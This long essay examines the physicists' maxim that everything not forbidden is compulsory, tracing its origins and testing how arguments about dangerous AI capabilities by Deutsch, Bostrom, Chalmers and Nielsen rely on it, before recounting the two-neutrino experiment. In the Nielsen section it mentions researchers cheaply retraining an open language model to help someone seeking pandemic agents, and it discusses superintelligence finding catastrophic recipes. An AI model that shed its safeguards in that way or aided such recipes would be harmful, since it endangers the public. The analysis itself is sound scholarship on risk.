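# Does what is possible get discovered? Dangerous AI capabilities and the record of physics

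## What the principle says and where it came from

The totalitarian principle is a half-joking maxim among physicists that everything not forbidden is compulsory. Taken literally, it means that if the laws of nature allow a particle, it exists, and if they allow a process, it happens somewhere.

Tachyons, hypothetical particles that always move faster than light, make a good test case for the principle. For decades physicists assumed that relativity ruled them out. Bilaniuk and Sudarshan (1969) argued in *Particles beyond the light barrier* that it does not. Bilaniuk, Brown and colleagues stated the argument in its simplest form in *More about tachyons*, an exchange printed in *Physics Today* that December. Einstein's equations have valid solutions that describe tachyons, so if the equations describe the universe accurately, and if solutions not forbidden are compulsory, tachyons must exist.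 Two experimenters at Princeton had already looked for them and found none, as *Physics Today*'s *Princetonians Fail to Find Faster‐than‐Light Particles* (1968) reported, and nobody has found one since. A failed search can't show whether some further law forbids tachyons, whether they exist but are very rare, whether nothing in the universe produces them, or whether the principle is false.

The possibility-to-actuality inference is the step from "X is not forbidden" to "X will happen, or will be discovered." People make it about technology as well as particles, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a careful version for technology. Some people argue similarly about AI that, because no law of nature or theorem of computing theory forbids a dangerous capability (an ability that could cause large-scale harm), some AI system will sooner or later have it.

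It looks like a single step, but for the conclusion to follow, five things have to be true:

1. X really is permitted, by the laws nobody has found yet as well as by the known ones.
2. X has a rate above zero. On each occasion when it could occur (each trial), there is some chance that it does.
3. There are enough trials. A one-in-a-billion event needs something like a billion trials before anyone should expect to see it. The total number of trials is the exposure.
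4. Some workable route leads to X. A thing can be perfectly stable and lawful while no natural process assembles it and no search process, such as evolution or a research programme, gets to it.
5. Where X needs people to bring it about, somebody makes the attempt.

For a radioactive atom, the last two hold automatically, since it decays without anyone's help. The second nearly does too, because in quantum mechanics a process that no law forbids usually has some probability, however small. None of this is automatic for machines and medicines. So particle physics, where the maxim developed, is about the most favorable field for it, and a good record there would not necessarily carry over to things that people have to build.

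### Five meanings of "possible"

Much of the trouble starts with the word "possible", which covers several quite different claims.

The weakest kind is logical possibility, which requires only that a description not contradict itself. A desk lamp that shines forever with no source of power is logically possible, but a table that is both square and round is not.

The next test is whether something is physically permitted, which means it is consistent with the laws of nature, even if nobody can bring it about. The lamp fails this test because it would violate the conservation of energy. A well-shuffled pack of cards that comes out in perfect order, by suit and rank, is physically permitted, but it is extremely unlikely because that is one of roughly 8 × 10^67 possible orders.

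Computing theory adds two more meanings, computable and tractable. An answer is computable if some program can find it in a finite time, however long. Suppose someone forgets a random twenty-character password but has a copy of the locked file. A short program that tries every string would eventually find the password, so it is computable. But with 95 characters to choose from, there are about 4 × 10^39 strings, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10^20 years. The universe is only about 10^10 years old. The search is therefore not tractable, meaning that no practical amount of computation would complete it. Trying all ten thousand four-digit PINs is tractable, since any phone could do it.

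Practical feasibility is also different from computational tractability. Trying all ten thousand PINs is an easy computation, but a thief with a stolen bank card can't do it, because the cash machine keeps the card after a few wrong guesses. He does much better to watch the owner enter the PIN beforehand, which is feasible and needs no computation. A tractable calculation can therefore be useless in practice, and even when one method is hopeless, the goal can still be achievable if another method exists.

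When physicists call something possible, they nearly always mean that it is physically permitted. In *Physics and the Totalitarian Principle*, the historian of science Kragh (2019) notes that this means compatible with the laws of nature, whether or not anyone knows those laws yet, but that physicists can only check against the laws they have. Early in the twentieth century, for instance, nothing in electron theory excluded "sub-electrons", particles with less than the electron's charge. By Kragh's account, the extended electroweak theory of the 1970s did exclude them. Physicists' judgments about what is permitted are therefore provisional, and an argument that starts from them is uncertain too.

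### The principle of plenitude

The idea is far older than particle physics. In *The Great Chain of Being* (1936), the historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named it the principle of plenitude, meaning that every genuine possibility becomes actual. He traced it to Plato's *Timaeus* and read Aristotle as an early opponent who held that a thing can be possible without ever existing.

Lovejoy distinguished two versions of the principle. In the static version, which Spinoza and Leibniz defended, every possibility is real and always has been. The temporal version took hold in the late eighteenth century, as natural philosophers began to think of nature as developing. In this version, every possibility becomes real at some time, but not necessarily now. Since nature is no longer taken to be just the surface of the Earth, this may happen anywhere in the universe.

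A single permitted thing that the world plainly lacks would refute the static version, but no observation could refute the temporal version. If somebody claims that a certain permitted molecule will form somewhere, at some time, one sighting would prove the claim, but a defender can always answer the lack of a sighting with "not yet", even after a billion years. A defender can also appeal to the past. Nobody has ever detected a free quark, a quark on its own outside a larger particle, but on the standard account of the early universe free quarks existed between about 10^-12 and 10^-6 seconds after the big bang. As Kragh notes, that is enough for free quarks to count as realised under the temporal principle.

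Such a claim would be testable if it gave a rate. If an event happens at random once a year on average, the chance of ten years passing without it is e^-10, or about 1 in 22,000, so ten years without the event are strong evidence that the stated rate is wrong. "It will happen eventually" gives no rate or date, so no wait, however long, can refute it. The claim may still be true, but its defenders can't cite the fact that it hasn't been refuted as evidence for it.

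Plenitude is also in tension with Occam's razor, the better-known rule of thumb that we should not assume more things than an explanation needs. Kragh quotes the philosopher Alan Baker on unicorns, which we should leave out according to Occam's razor but include according to the principle of plenitude.

### Gell-Mann's footnote

Physicists usually credit the modern maxim to Murray Gell-Mann, who later proposed quarks. Kragh calls this attribution "essentially a myth", though it is based on a real footnote.

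In a 1956 paper, Gell-Mann studied which reactions can happen among baryons, antibaryons and mesons, the particles subject to the strong nuclear force. He assumed that any such process takes place "with appreciable probability" unless a conservation law forbids it. A conservation law requires the total of some quantity, such as electric charge, to stay the same. He called his assumption the principle of compulsory strong interactions and compared it to life in a perfect totalitarian state: "Anything that is not compulsory is forbidden." He warned that the principle was "somewhat dangerous" to use because, even if the laws in his paper were right, other laws might forbid some of the processes he was treating as allowed.

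The original claim covered one family of particles, was explicit about the rate, and came with a warning about the first of the five steps. Later versions kept the joke but mostly dropped the restrictions.

Another of Kragh's reasons for denying Gell-Mann the credit rests on a logical mistake. He holds that "not compulsory, therefore forbidden" is the converse of the maxim, and Science News' *Murray Gell-Mann’s ‘totalitarian principle’ is the modern version of Plato’s plenitude*, a summary of his paper, also says Gell-Mann inverted the phrase. Contributors to the nForum, a discussion board for mathematicians and physicists, noticed the mistake. The maxim is "if not forbidden, then compulsory". Swapping the two halves and negating both gives the contrapositive, "if not compulsory, then forbidden", which in ordinary logic is true exactly when the original is. The converse would be "if compulsory,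 then not forbidden", which is trivial. Gell-Mann's slogan and the later one are therefore logically equivalent, but they differ in how much of nature they cover.

### The ants, and other disputed origins

Many people credit the line to the novelist T. H. White. In *The Once and Future King*, the wizard Merlyn turns the young Arthur into an ant, and Arthur finds the notice "EVERYTHING NOT FORBIDDEN IS COMPULSORY" over each tunnel into the ant fortress. George Trigg, who edited *Physical Review Letters*, complained in a letter to *Physics Today* in October 1970 that Gell-Mann was getting the credit for White's line. Bilaniuk and Sudarshan replied that the ant episode dated from 1939 and was missing from a supposedly unabridged paperback.

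Kragh checked the editions and found that the 1938 and 1939 printings of *The Sword in the Stone* don't have the notice; in them Merlyn turns the boy into a grass snake. The ants first appear in the revised text of 1958, two years after Gell-Mann's footnote, so Gell-Mann can't have taken the phrase from the published novel. The 1939 date probably comes from the copyright line of *The Once and Future King*, which lists 1939 and 1940 ahead of 1958. The paperback without ants was presumably a reprint of the older text.

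According to the publisher's statement in White's *The Book of Merlyn* (1977), White originally wrote the ant episode for that book, a fifth volume that he submitted late in 1941 and that stayed unpublished until after his death. The episode is therefore older than the footnote, but that draft may not have included the notice over the tunnels, and Gell-Mann could hardly have read it.

Others have credited the phrase to George Orwell. Gell-Mann's biographer George Johnson traced it to *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which contains nothing like it. Kragh thought Gell-Mann had never commented on the matter, but the second edition of Johnson's biography mentions a letter in which Gell-Mann named Orwell as the source. Most likely Gell-Mann was using a phrase that was already going around. The journalist John Whittaker reported it in December 1939 as a saying about life in Mussolini's Italy, and Robert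 Heinlein put almost the same words into a short story in 1940.

A more important disagreement is about what Gell-Mann meant. Cabello (2019), in *The problem of quantum correlations and the totalitarian principle*, credits White with the slogan and describes the footnote as a point about the sum over paths, the quantum rule by which every allowed path contributes to the probability of an outcome. In the passage that Kragh reproduces, Gell-Mann does not mention paths. He writes that the processes actually take place, which is a much stronger claim than that they enter into a calculation.

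### From a footnote to a general rule

Mael Melvin of Florida State University seems to have been the first physicist to turn the footnote into a general rule, in a 1960 essay that cited Gell-Mann. Three years later Kenneth Ford, who apparently hadn't got the idea from either of them, wrote in a popular book on particles that any behaviour conservation laws don't prohibit will occur "sooner or later". He saw this as a new idea of what a law of nature is, since on this view the fundamental laws forbid some things and allow everything else. In a *Scientific American* article on magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with a single magnetic pole, he gave a version he admitted was crude: "Anything that *can* happen *does* happen."

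Ford also put a limit on the rule, though people who repeat the rule tend to forget the limit. The Earth has one moon and Venus has none, but he didn't think physicists should look for a law that forbids Venus from having a moon. The number of moons a planet has depends on its history, as do a great many other facts, including most facts about which machines exist in a given century.

In 1969 Bilaniuk and Sudarshan called the maxim, which colleagues jokingly named after Gell-Mann, an "unwritten precept" of modern physics. They credited this kind of reasoning with discoveries "from neutrinos to radio galaxies". Kragh disagrees about the neutrino. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the particle in 1930 because energy seemed to disappear when certain nuclei decayed. That December he told a colleague that he didn't much believe in it, since somebody ought to have observed it already. He changed his mind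 within about a year, but he never considered consistency with the laws of physics enough reason to believe in it. Gell-Mann didn't follow the maxim either. His theory allowed quarks, but he regarded them as fictitious for several years.

The commentator Poleg, in *Everything Not Forbidden Is Compulsory*, credits Gell-Mann and extends the rule even further, beyond physics to any "fast-moving evolutionary environment". Poleg adds that someone is going to try whatever is not forbidden. This claim is the fifth step in the list above, and nothing in particle physics supports it.

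### How physicists use it

Kragh concludes that physicists use the maxim to decide what to investigate, and very rarely as a premise. A physicist who notices that theory allows some particle has a reason to look for it, but only a search can show whether it exists. Physicists also apply the maxim in reverse. If a process that ought to happen never does, they suspect a law they haven't found, which is how some of them came to think that there was more than one kind of neutrino.

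Kragh thinks the maxim "lacks conviction" as a description of what exists. No known law forbids complex atoms made entirely of antimatter, but nobody has found one in nature. He writes that when the maxim appears in research papers, it is always an afterthought that makes no difference to the result.

"Always" is a little too strong, because Cabello uses a version of the maxim in a proof about quantum correlations, the statistical patterns that link the results of different measurements on quantum systems. He makes two assumptions about experiments and shows that quantum theory allows exactly the largest set of correlations consistent with them. In his version, "anything" means any such correlation, "forbidden" means excluded by those two assumptions, and "compulsory" means only that some preparation and some set of measurements would produce the correlation, whether or not anyone carries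 them out. He can defend the maxim in this form because he drops the claim that the thing will happen.

Other careful versions of the principle are also weaker. Paul Dirac, arguing for monopoles in 1931, wrote only that "one would be surprised if Nature had made no use of it". The philosopher Mario Bunge proposed in 1976 that consistent chance events are likely to occur in the long run if they are repetitive. His wording already includes the second and third steps, and it does not cover one-off events.

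Kragh suggests that the modern principle covers whatever exists in nature or can be created in the laboratory. That would include antihydrogen, the simplest anti-atom, which physicists have made in minute amounts, and metamaterials, engineered substances with optical properties that no known natural material has. The Russian physicist Victor Veselago worked out in the late 1960s that a material could bend light the "wrong" way, but decades passed before anyone built one. Widening the principle like this makes it partly a claim about what people make. The laws of physics allowed antihydrogen before physicists made any, and it exists on Earth because they built the apparatus and ran it.

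## How arguments about dangerous technology and AI use the inference

Anyone who argues from what physics permits to what technology will do has to say what would bring the technology about, since a dangerous machine isn't expected to appear spontaneously, the way an unstable atom decays. Proposed causes include knowledge, continued research and a machine more intelligent than its makers. The best-known arguments differ mostly in which cause they propose and how much it has to explain.

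### Deutsch and the right knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, puts knowledge there. In his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he sorts every imaginable physical change, including any "to be performed in a given time with given resources", into two bins. In the wording that *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, a page of extracts, reproduces, a change is either impossible because the laws of nature forbid it or "achievable, given the right knowledge". Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, argued for this roughly as follows:

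1. No law of nature forbids a certain change.
2. If something still stands in the way, either more knowledge or wealth could remove the obstacle, or nothing that anyone could ever learn would remove it.
3. An obstacle that no knowledge could remove would amount to a law of nature, and premise 1 rules that out.
4. So with the right knowledge, people could bring the change about as accurately as they liked, short of perfection.

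This is a claim about what can be done. In *Constructor Theory of Probability*, which develops Deutsch's framework, Marletto (2015) says that a possible task may never happen, because nobody may ever build the device that would perform it. Nor does the fact that something happens show that anyone can make it happen reliably. Dice players sometimes roll a seven, but it doesn't follow that anyone can roll one on demand. Deutsch gives the example of car parts left in a heap. Jostling molecules assemble them into a car at some minute rate, but the parts rust much faster, so in practice making a car takes a factory.

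The locked file with the forgotten password shows how little we learn about the future from knowing that something is achievable. The knowledge needed to open it is one line of text, but anyone who lacks it has no practical way to guess it. Deutsch told the journalist John Horgan in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch* that he expects progress to continue, but he gave that as a separate opinion.

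*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises the objection that "problems can be solved if we know how" looks like a tautology. It answers that Deutsch is making a claim about barriers, since he thinks the laws of physics are the only ones. That's a fair defence, because the claim could be false. Physics might permit something that no possible knowledge would let us achieve, which Deutsch denies. He discusses one awkward case himself, a change that needs conditions from the early universe which nobody could recreate today. He answers that such conditions belong in the description of the task, so the task is possible or impossible for all time. This preserves the division between possible and impossible tasks, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to perform the task now.

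Barnum (2012) objected in a review of the book that Deutsch undermines some of his more confident claims by believing that our best theories may well be false. Barnum had quantum theory in mind, but the objection also applies to the two bins, because physicists can only sort things by the laws they currently accept.

Deutsch starts from the first step of the inference, that the thing is permitted, and argues that a route exists for anyone who knows enough. He leaves out how likely the thing is, how many trials there will be and whether anyone will try, which he doesn't need because he isn't making a forecast. His claim applies equally to weapons and cures, and when Horgan asked what worried him most, he named weapons of mass destruction in the hands of people with evil ideologies.

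### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) makes a forecast he calls the technological completion conjecture. If scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". By a possible technology he means one consistent with physical laws and material constraints. The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't require people to build every machine that would work. For example, if nobody had ever built an airship, aeroplanes would still have given people the ability to fly.

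His reasoning comes to this:

1. Some possible technology would provide the capability.
2. Research and development continue.
3. General progress in instruments and understanding makes neglected routes easier, or opens roundabout ones.
4. Eventually one of the routes is so easy that a tiny effort is enough, and somebody makes it.
5. So people obtain the capability.

On this view, decisions about research funding change the order in which capabilities arrive but not which ones eventually arrive. In a footnote, Bostrom compares the possible capabilities to a large but finite box, and research effort to sand poured into it. Where people pour determines where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills if they keep pouring.

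Bostrom says that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be too hard to develop, however long people worked on it. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. In the sand picture, the first exception is a sealed compartment in the box. The picture leaves out the second because it doesn't represent researchers' choices about what to pursue. Bostrom adds that one could accept the conjecture but expect research to stop before the box is full, and that having a capability doesn't mean using it.

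The conjecture makes permission, the first step, a condition, and its requirement that research not cease provides the trials. Bostrom argues for the route and the attempt together in premises 3 and 4. His argument depends on how fast general progress makes a technology easier to develop, but he gives no rate. Suppose a neglected technology needs a million times more effort than anyone will spend on it. If general progress halves the effort needed every decade, the technology comes within reach in about two hundred years. But if each decade brings a smaller improvement than the last, it may never do so.

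### The urn of inventions

Ten years later Bostrom applied the idea to technologies that could destroy their inventors. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The argument runs:

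1. The urn contains a black ball.
2. Research continues.
3. If research continues, people eventually draw the black ball.
4. Nobody can put a ball back, since people can't un-invent things.
5. So civilization gets destroyed, unless it changes in a way that protects it.

Bostrom writes that "we will eventually reach it and pull it out" in answer to the question "What if there is a black ball in the urn?" He calls it an open question whether there is one, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel at all confident that there isn't.

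Premise 3 restates the completion conjecture without the supporting argument or the two exceptions. It is also part of his formal definition of the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition as weak preventive policing, weak global governance and a wide range of human motives, including those of a few people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Anyone who believes that a black ball exists but that nobody will ever find it must therefore reject the hypothesis.

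To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom retells the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. Leo Szilard had the idea in 1933, on a walk, after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine". A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would have worked out the reason. Confiscating all the glass, metal and batteries would have been hopeless. Bostrom concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard".

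Physics does not permit easy nukes, as Bostrom himself says, so the story is no evidence that the urn contains a black ball. It does illustrate that nobody in 1933 knew enough to rule them out, and that secrecy would probably have failed if they had been possible. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Nielsen (2023) illustrates the luck with a calculation. A kiloton of explosive energy, bought as electricity at five cents a kilowatt-hour, would cost around $50,000, so the energy isn't what makes a first bomb expensive. He also imagines a planet, governed by the real laws of chemistry, with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire is. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and once somebody learned enough chemistry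 to light the sand, the fire could spread across the planet.

The main criticism of Bostrom's urn is that it treats technological development as essentially random. Ćirković makes this objection in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. He argues that inventions grow out of neighbouring inventions by steps that people can explain, so researchers could map the "tech tree", find the black balls and avoid them. To those who think the map would be too complicated to draw, he answers that people have often called things impossible that turned out to be easy. That is weak evidence, since a list of famous mistakes leaves out the times when the pessimists were right. His proposal also has trouble with the case Bostrom describes, because if the dangerous thing is as simple as glass, metal and a battery, a map that shows where it is comes close to being the recipe. Nielsen makes a similar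 point when he compares such recipes to demons that people can summon just by saying their names.

Directed search can also make the danger worse. Nielsen argues that random processes have tried only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, even over billions of years, while someone who understands the subject can go straight to the catastrophic ones. It is therefore less reassuring than it seems that nature hasn't stumbled on such an arrangement. He also points out that whether a ball is black depends on its surroundings. For example, whether a molecule can start a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, which are a product of history as well as physics.

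### Chalmers and absent defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers deals more carefully with the possibility that nobody makes the attempt. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues:

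1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If there is AI, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, then soon after, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. So before too long, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a decision to stop, or a ban would count. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that would prevent superintelligence, because then he would be arguing only that superintelligence will happen unless something prevents it.

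The clause rests on a principle, stated in a footnote, that people who have the capacity to do something and enough motivation will do it if circumstances are reasonably favourable. The principle assumes that such people will make the attempt. It also leaves a loophole, which he acknowledges, because a lack of resources might count as a defeater or might show that the capacity never existed. If human-level AI had turned out to cost more than the world economy produces, a defender of the argument could have called that cost a defeater, while a critic could have said it showed that premise 1 was false.

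Chalmers supports premise 1 mainly with an argument about the brain. He argues that the brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey laws, and that humans will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. An emulated brain would be AI. He also argues from evolution, but gave that argument a secondary role in his reply to 26 commentaries on the article.

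Chalmers's argument relies on the inference in its premise about our capacity to emulate the brain. He gives two reasons for that premise. The first is that computers can simulate any physical process as closely as we like. This is roughly the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, and it concerns only what is possible. The second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight. This amounts to the completion conjecture applied to a single organ. When the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex, Chalmers allowed more time: this century for simulating cells and their connections, another for the remaining structure, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these were seat-of-the-pants estimates.

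### What the brain proves

If a human being has done something, then some physical system can do it, which is the strongest evidence we can have that the laws of nature allow it. The only way to reject this inference is to hold that the mind depends on something nonphysical that no artificial system could have or imitate. Chalmers finds little evidence for that view, though he doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled. The brain also shows that at least one process, evolution, has produced such a system, but not that engineers can find another process that would.

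It proves much less about anything above the human level. Chalmers points out that emulating a brain more accurately gives a better copy of that brain, not a more intelligent one. He compares this with biological reproduction, the standard method of producing human-level intelligence, because getting better at reproducing doesn't produce geniuses either. His second premise therefore needs an "extendible" method, one that people can easily improve, such as machine learning.

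| Claimed ability of an AI system | What human brains show | What the claim still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer network | People do it, so nature permits it | A way to give a machine the skill |
| Doing a scientist's work a thousand times faster, in a million copies | The work is possible | Fast enough hardware, and enough of it |
| Being as far beyond people as people are beyond mice | Nothing directly | Room above the human level, and a method that keeps improving |
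| Designing a cheap weapon that could end civilization | Weapon designers are possible | A weapon of that kind that nature permits |

Machines already have some abilities above the human level, which is better evidence that those abilities are possible than the brain is. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites the Go program AlphaGo Master, which Ke Jie, one of the best players in history, called a "God of Go", so we know that superhuman play is possible in Go. Chalmers said more generally, in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a discussion with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that all the humans who have ever lived occupy "the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. That may well be true, but we can't infer from the size of the space how many of the other minds are more capable than ours, or whether anyone could create them.

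The third premise, from AI+ to AI++, depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He says that it might fail. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The gains never stop, but they total only about 21 percent. The AI researcher Drew McDermott pressed this objection, and Chalmers replied that by his definitions each new system has to beat its predecessor by at least some fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether such a successor will always appear, and we can't settle that from the existence of brains.

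### Dangers "latent in nature"

Nielsen makes the argument about dangerous AI capabilities in very nearly the words of the inference. His 2025 essay asks whether dangerous capabilities are "latent in our universe, and likely to be discovered". His main worry is the power that artificial superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, and a rogue machine is only one special case. The argument can be set out like this:

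1. Nature may permit "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity.
2. The understanding that brings great benefits also uncovers great dangers, as quantum mechanics led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.
3. Superintelligent systems would quickly find recipes that people would have needed centuries to discover, or would never have discovered.
4. Safeguards won't keep the recipes from everyone, because some developers will leave the safeguards out and others will remove them.
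5. Some people would use such a recipe.
6. So superintelligence could bring about a catastrophe even if many individual systems refuse to help.

Nielsen covers more of the five steps than the others do. Premise 3 supplies both the trials and the route, and he argues that someone would make the attempt instead of assuming it. For premise 4, he cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt's group, which spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly released language model to be far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents. For premise 5, he cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose leaders set out to bring about the apocalypse and attacked people with sarin in the 1990s. He assumes superintelligence from the start, so his argument is not evidence about whether or when it will arrive.

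Premise 1 is the hardest to support. Nielsen says nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. His main example is a hypothetical virus that combines several dangerous traits, and he argues that it has a considerable chance of being possible because viruses with each trait already exist. But the fact that some animals weigh five tons and others fly doesn't show that a five-ton animal could fly. As he notes, biologists have already combined some traits, in one case by accident, but each further combination needs its own evidence.

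*Which Future?* (Nielsen 2026) adds the example of the 1954 Castle Bravo test. The hydrogen bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would stay inert. The test shows that experts can miss a destructive possibility in a device they built themselves, but it gives much less support to the idea that there is a cheap recipe for ending humanity. Nielsen calls it "very likely" that superintelligence would find one, but he presents this as an intuition that people with other backgrounds don't share.

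The reply he takes most seriously is that societies deal with dangers as they come up, as they did with the ozone hole. He accepts that this has mostly worked and will keep working for a while, but doubts that institutions could keep up with discoveries that arrive ten or a hundred times faster.

Nielsen writes in the 2026 essay that "almost all possible technologies will never be invented", however long people search, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially. A device that involves just 300 yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10^90 versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This needn't contradict Bostrom, whose conjecture is about basic capabilities, since a huge number of designs may all provide the same capability. But a recipe for ruin that only a few designs could provide might stay hidden forever, even from a superintelligence. For Nielsen's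 warning to be right, the dangerous recipes have to be simple, or close to things that people want anyway. He argues that many of them are close, since biologists who learn to make a virus safe enough for gene therapy also learn what would make one more harmful, but nobody knows how close the worst ones are.

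## How physicists misjudged what is permitted

Deutsch, Bostrom and Nielsen all start from a judgment about what the laws of nature permit, and as Gell-Mann warned, an undiscovered law can overturn that judgment. Physicists have since thought that permitted things were forbidden and vice versa, and they have changed their minds about one process twice.

### The missing muon decay

The muon is much like the electron but about 207 times heavier. After about two millionths of a second it decays into an electron and two neutrinos, which are very light, electrically neutral particles that hardly interact with matter. In the 1950s physicists saw no reason the two neutrinos shouldn't sometimes annihilate each other, leaving only an electron and a photon. That decay would conserve energy, momentum and electric charge.

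In 1958 Gerald Feinberg calculated how often a muon should decay into an electron and a photon. He assumed that the weak force, which causes such decays, works through a charged carrier particle called the W boson. The muon could briefly become a W and a neutrino, the W could give off a photon, and the W and the neutrino could then combine into an electron. *Lepton Numbers in the framework of Neutrino Mixing* gives the predicted share of decays as α/(24π), or about 1 in 10,000, where α is about 1/137 and measures the strength of electromagnetism. Around 1960 experimenters knew that the true share was below about 1 in 100 million, less than roughly a ten-thousandth of the prediction. In a lecture that Kragh quotes, the physicist Leon Lederman said of the decay, "It conserves everything you can think of, and yet it is not observed."

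Physicists first took Feinberg's paper as proof that the W did not exist, as Schwartz (1988) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *The First High Energy Neutrino Experiment*. They were wrong, and experimenters at CERN found the W in 1983. Feinberg had pointed out another possibility, that the two neutrinos might be of different kinds and so unable to annihilate.

In 1960 T. D. Lee and C. N. Yang showed that getting rid of the W would do little to explain the missing decay. In the simplest theory without it, the chance of a weak collision grows with the square of the energy. At about 300 GeV (a proton's mass is equivalent to about 1 GeV) the probabilities would add up to more than 100 percent, so something has to stop the growth before then. Lee and Yang argued that this would involve electric charges that could emit a photon, and that the missing decay would therefore still occur at a rate of about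 1 in 100,000. That left two kinds of neutrino as by far the best explanation.

### The two-neutrino experiment

Schwartz, Lederman, Jack Steinberger and four colleagues tested this at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York. Their beam consisted of neutrinos created together with muons. When these neutrinos hit matter, they should produce electrons as often as muons if there is only one kind of neutrino, but only muons if there are two.

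Neutrinos almost never hit anything. Schwartz says that one from radioactive decay would on average cross a light year of lead without a collision. The team needed a great many neutrinos, at high energies, where collisions are more likely. They fired 15 GeV protons into a beryllium target to make pions, which decay in flight into muons and neutrinos. A steel wall 13.5 metres thick, built from the deck plates of a dismantled cruiser, stopped nearly everything except the neutrinos. According to APS Physics' *Landmarks—Discovery of a 2nd Kind of Neutrino*, only about one pion in 10^24 would have got through.

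A ten-ton spark chamber stood behind the wall. It was a stack of 90 aluminium plates with gas-filled gaps between them. A charged particle leaves a trail of sparks across the gaps. Muons make long, clean tracks, while electrons make ragged showers. To avoid recording cosmic rays, the team switched the detector on only while protons were hitting the target, so it was live for about five and a half seconds in several months of running.

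*History of accelerator neutrino beams* (2018) reports that about 3.5 × 10^17 protons went into the target. The team found 113 events that met its criteria.

| Type of event | Number | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Short single tracks | 49 | Mostly background from stray neutrons |
| Longer single tracks | 34 | Muons, about 5 of them from cosmic rays |
| Several tracks from one point | 22 | Neutrino collisions, presumably making a muon and pions |
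| Showers | 8 | Possible electrons, 6 of them comparable with the longer muon tracks |

That leaves 29 single muons from neutrinos. If there were only one kind of neutrino, there should have been about 29 electrons too. The detector caught 67 percent of the electrons in a calibration run, so the team should have seen about 19. They saw six showers, which didn't look like the calibration electrons and all came from the first part of the run, when neutrons were still leaking around the shield. Even if all six had been electrons, a count that low with 19 expected would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 such experiments.

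To check that neutrinos caused the events, they also moved some of the shielding close to the target, leaving the pions an eighth of the original distance in which to decay. The rate fell from 1.46 events per 10^16 protons to about 0.3.

So there are two kinds of neutrino, and a new conservation law came with them. Each muon and muon neutrino has a "muon number" of +1, and their antiparticles have −1. Electrons and electron neutrinos have an "electron number" that works the same way. In ordinary muon decay, a muon neutrino carries off the muon number, and the electron's +1 cancels the −1 of an electron antineutrino. The new law forbids a muon from turning into an electron and a photon, because the muon number would drop from 1 to 0 and the electron number would rise from 0 to 1.

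But this law isn't exact either. In 1998 the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan showed that neutrinos change from one kind to another in flight. Takhistov (2026), in *Experimental Tests of Baryon and Lepton Number Conservation*, explains that this preserves the total lepton count but not the separate count for each kind. The missing muon decay is therefore permitted, but at a rate far too low for anyone to have seen it. In forty years physicists went from thinking it was allowed to thinking it was forbidden and back again.

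### Inferring a law from what never happens

Lederman was using the totalitarian principle in reverse, to infer a law that nobody had found. This has been more productive for physicists than the forward version, but it has two weaknesses. It needs a predicted rate, because without Feinberg's 1 in 10,000 nobody would have known that the missing decays were surprising. It also shows only that some assumption is wrong, not which one, and in this case physicists first rejected a correct assumption.

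Ernst Stueckelberg had reasoned this way in 1938 about why protons last. A proton could turn into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and light without violating conservation of energy, momentum or electric charge, but nobody had ever seen a heavy particle turn into light ones. "We shall therefore demand a conservation law of heavy charge," he wrote. In his scheme, as *E.C.G. Stueckelberg* describes it, each particle has an electric charge and a heavy charge, which is 1 for protons and neutrons and 0 for electrons and neutrinos. If the total heavy charge can't change, a neutron can still become a proton, but a proton can't become a positron.

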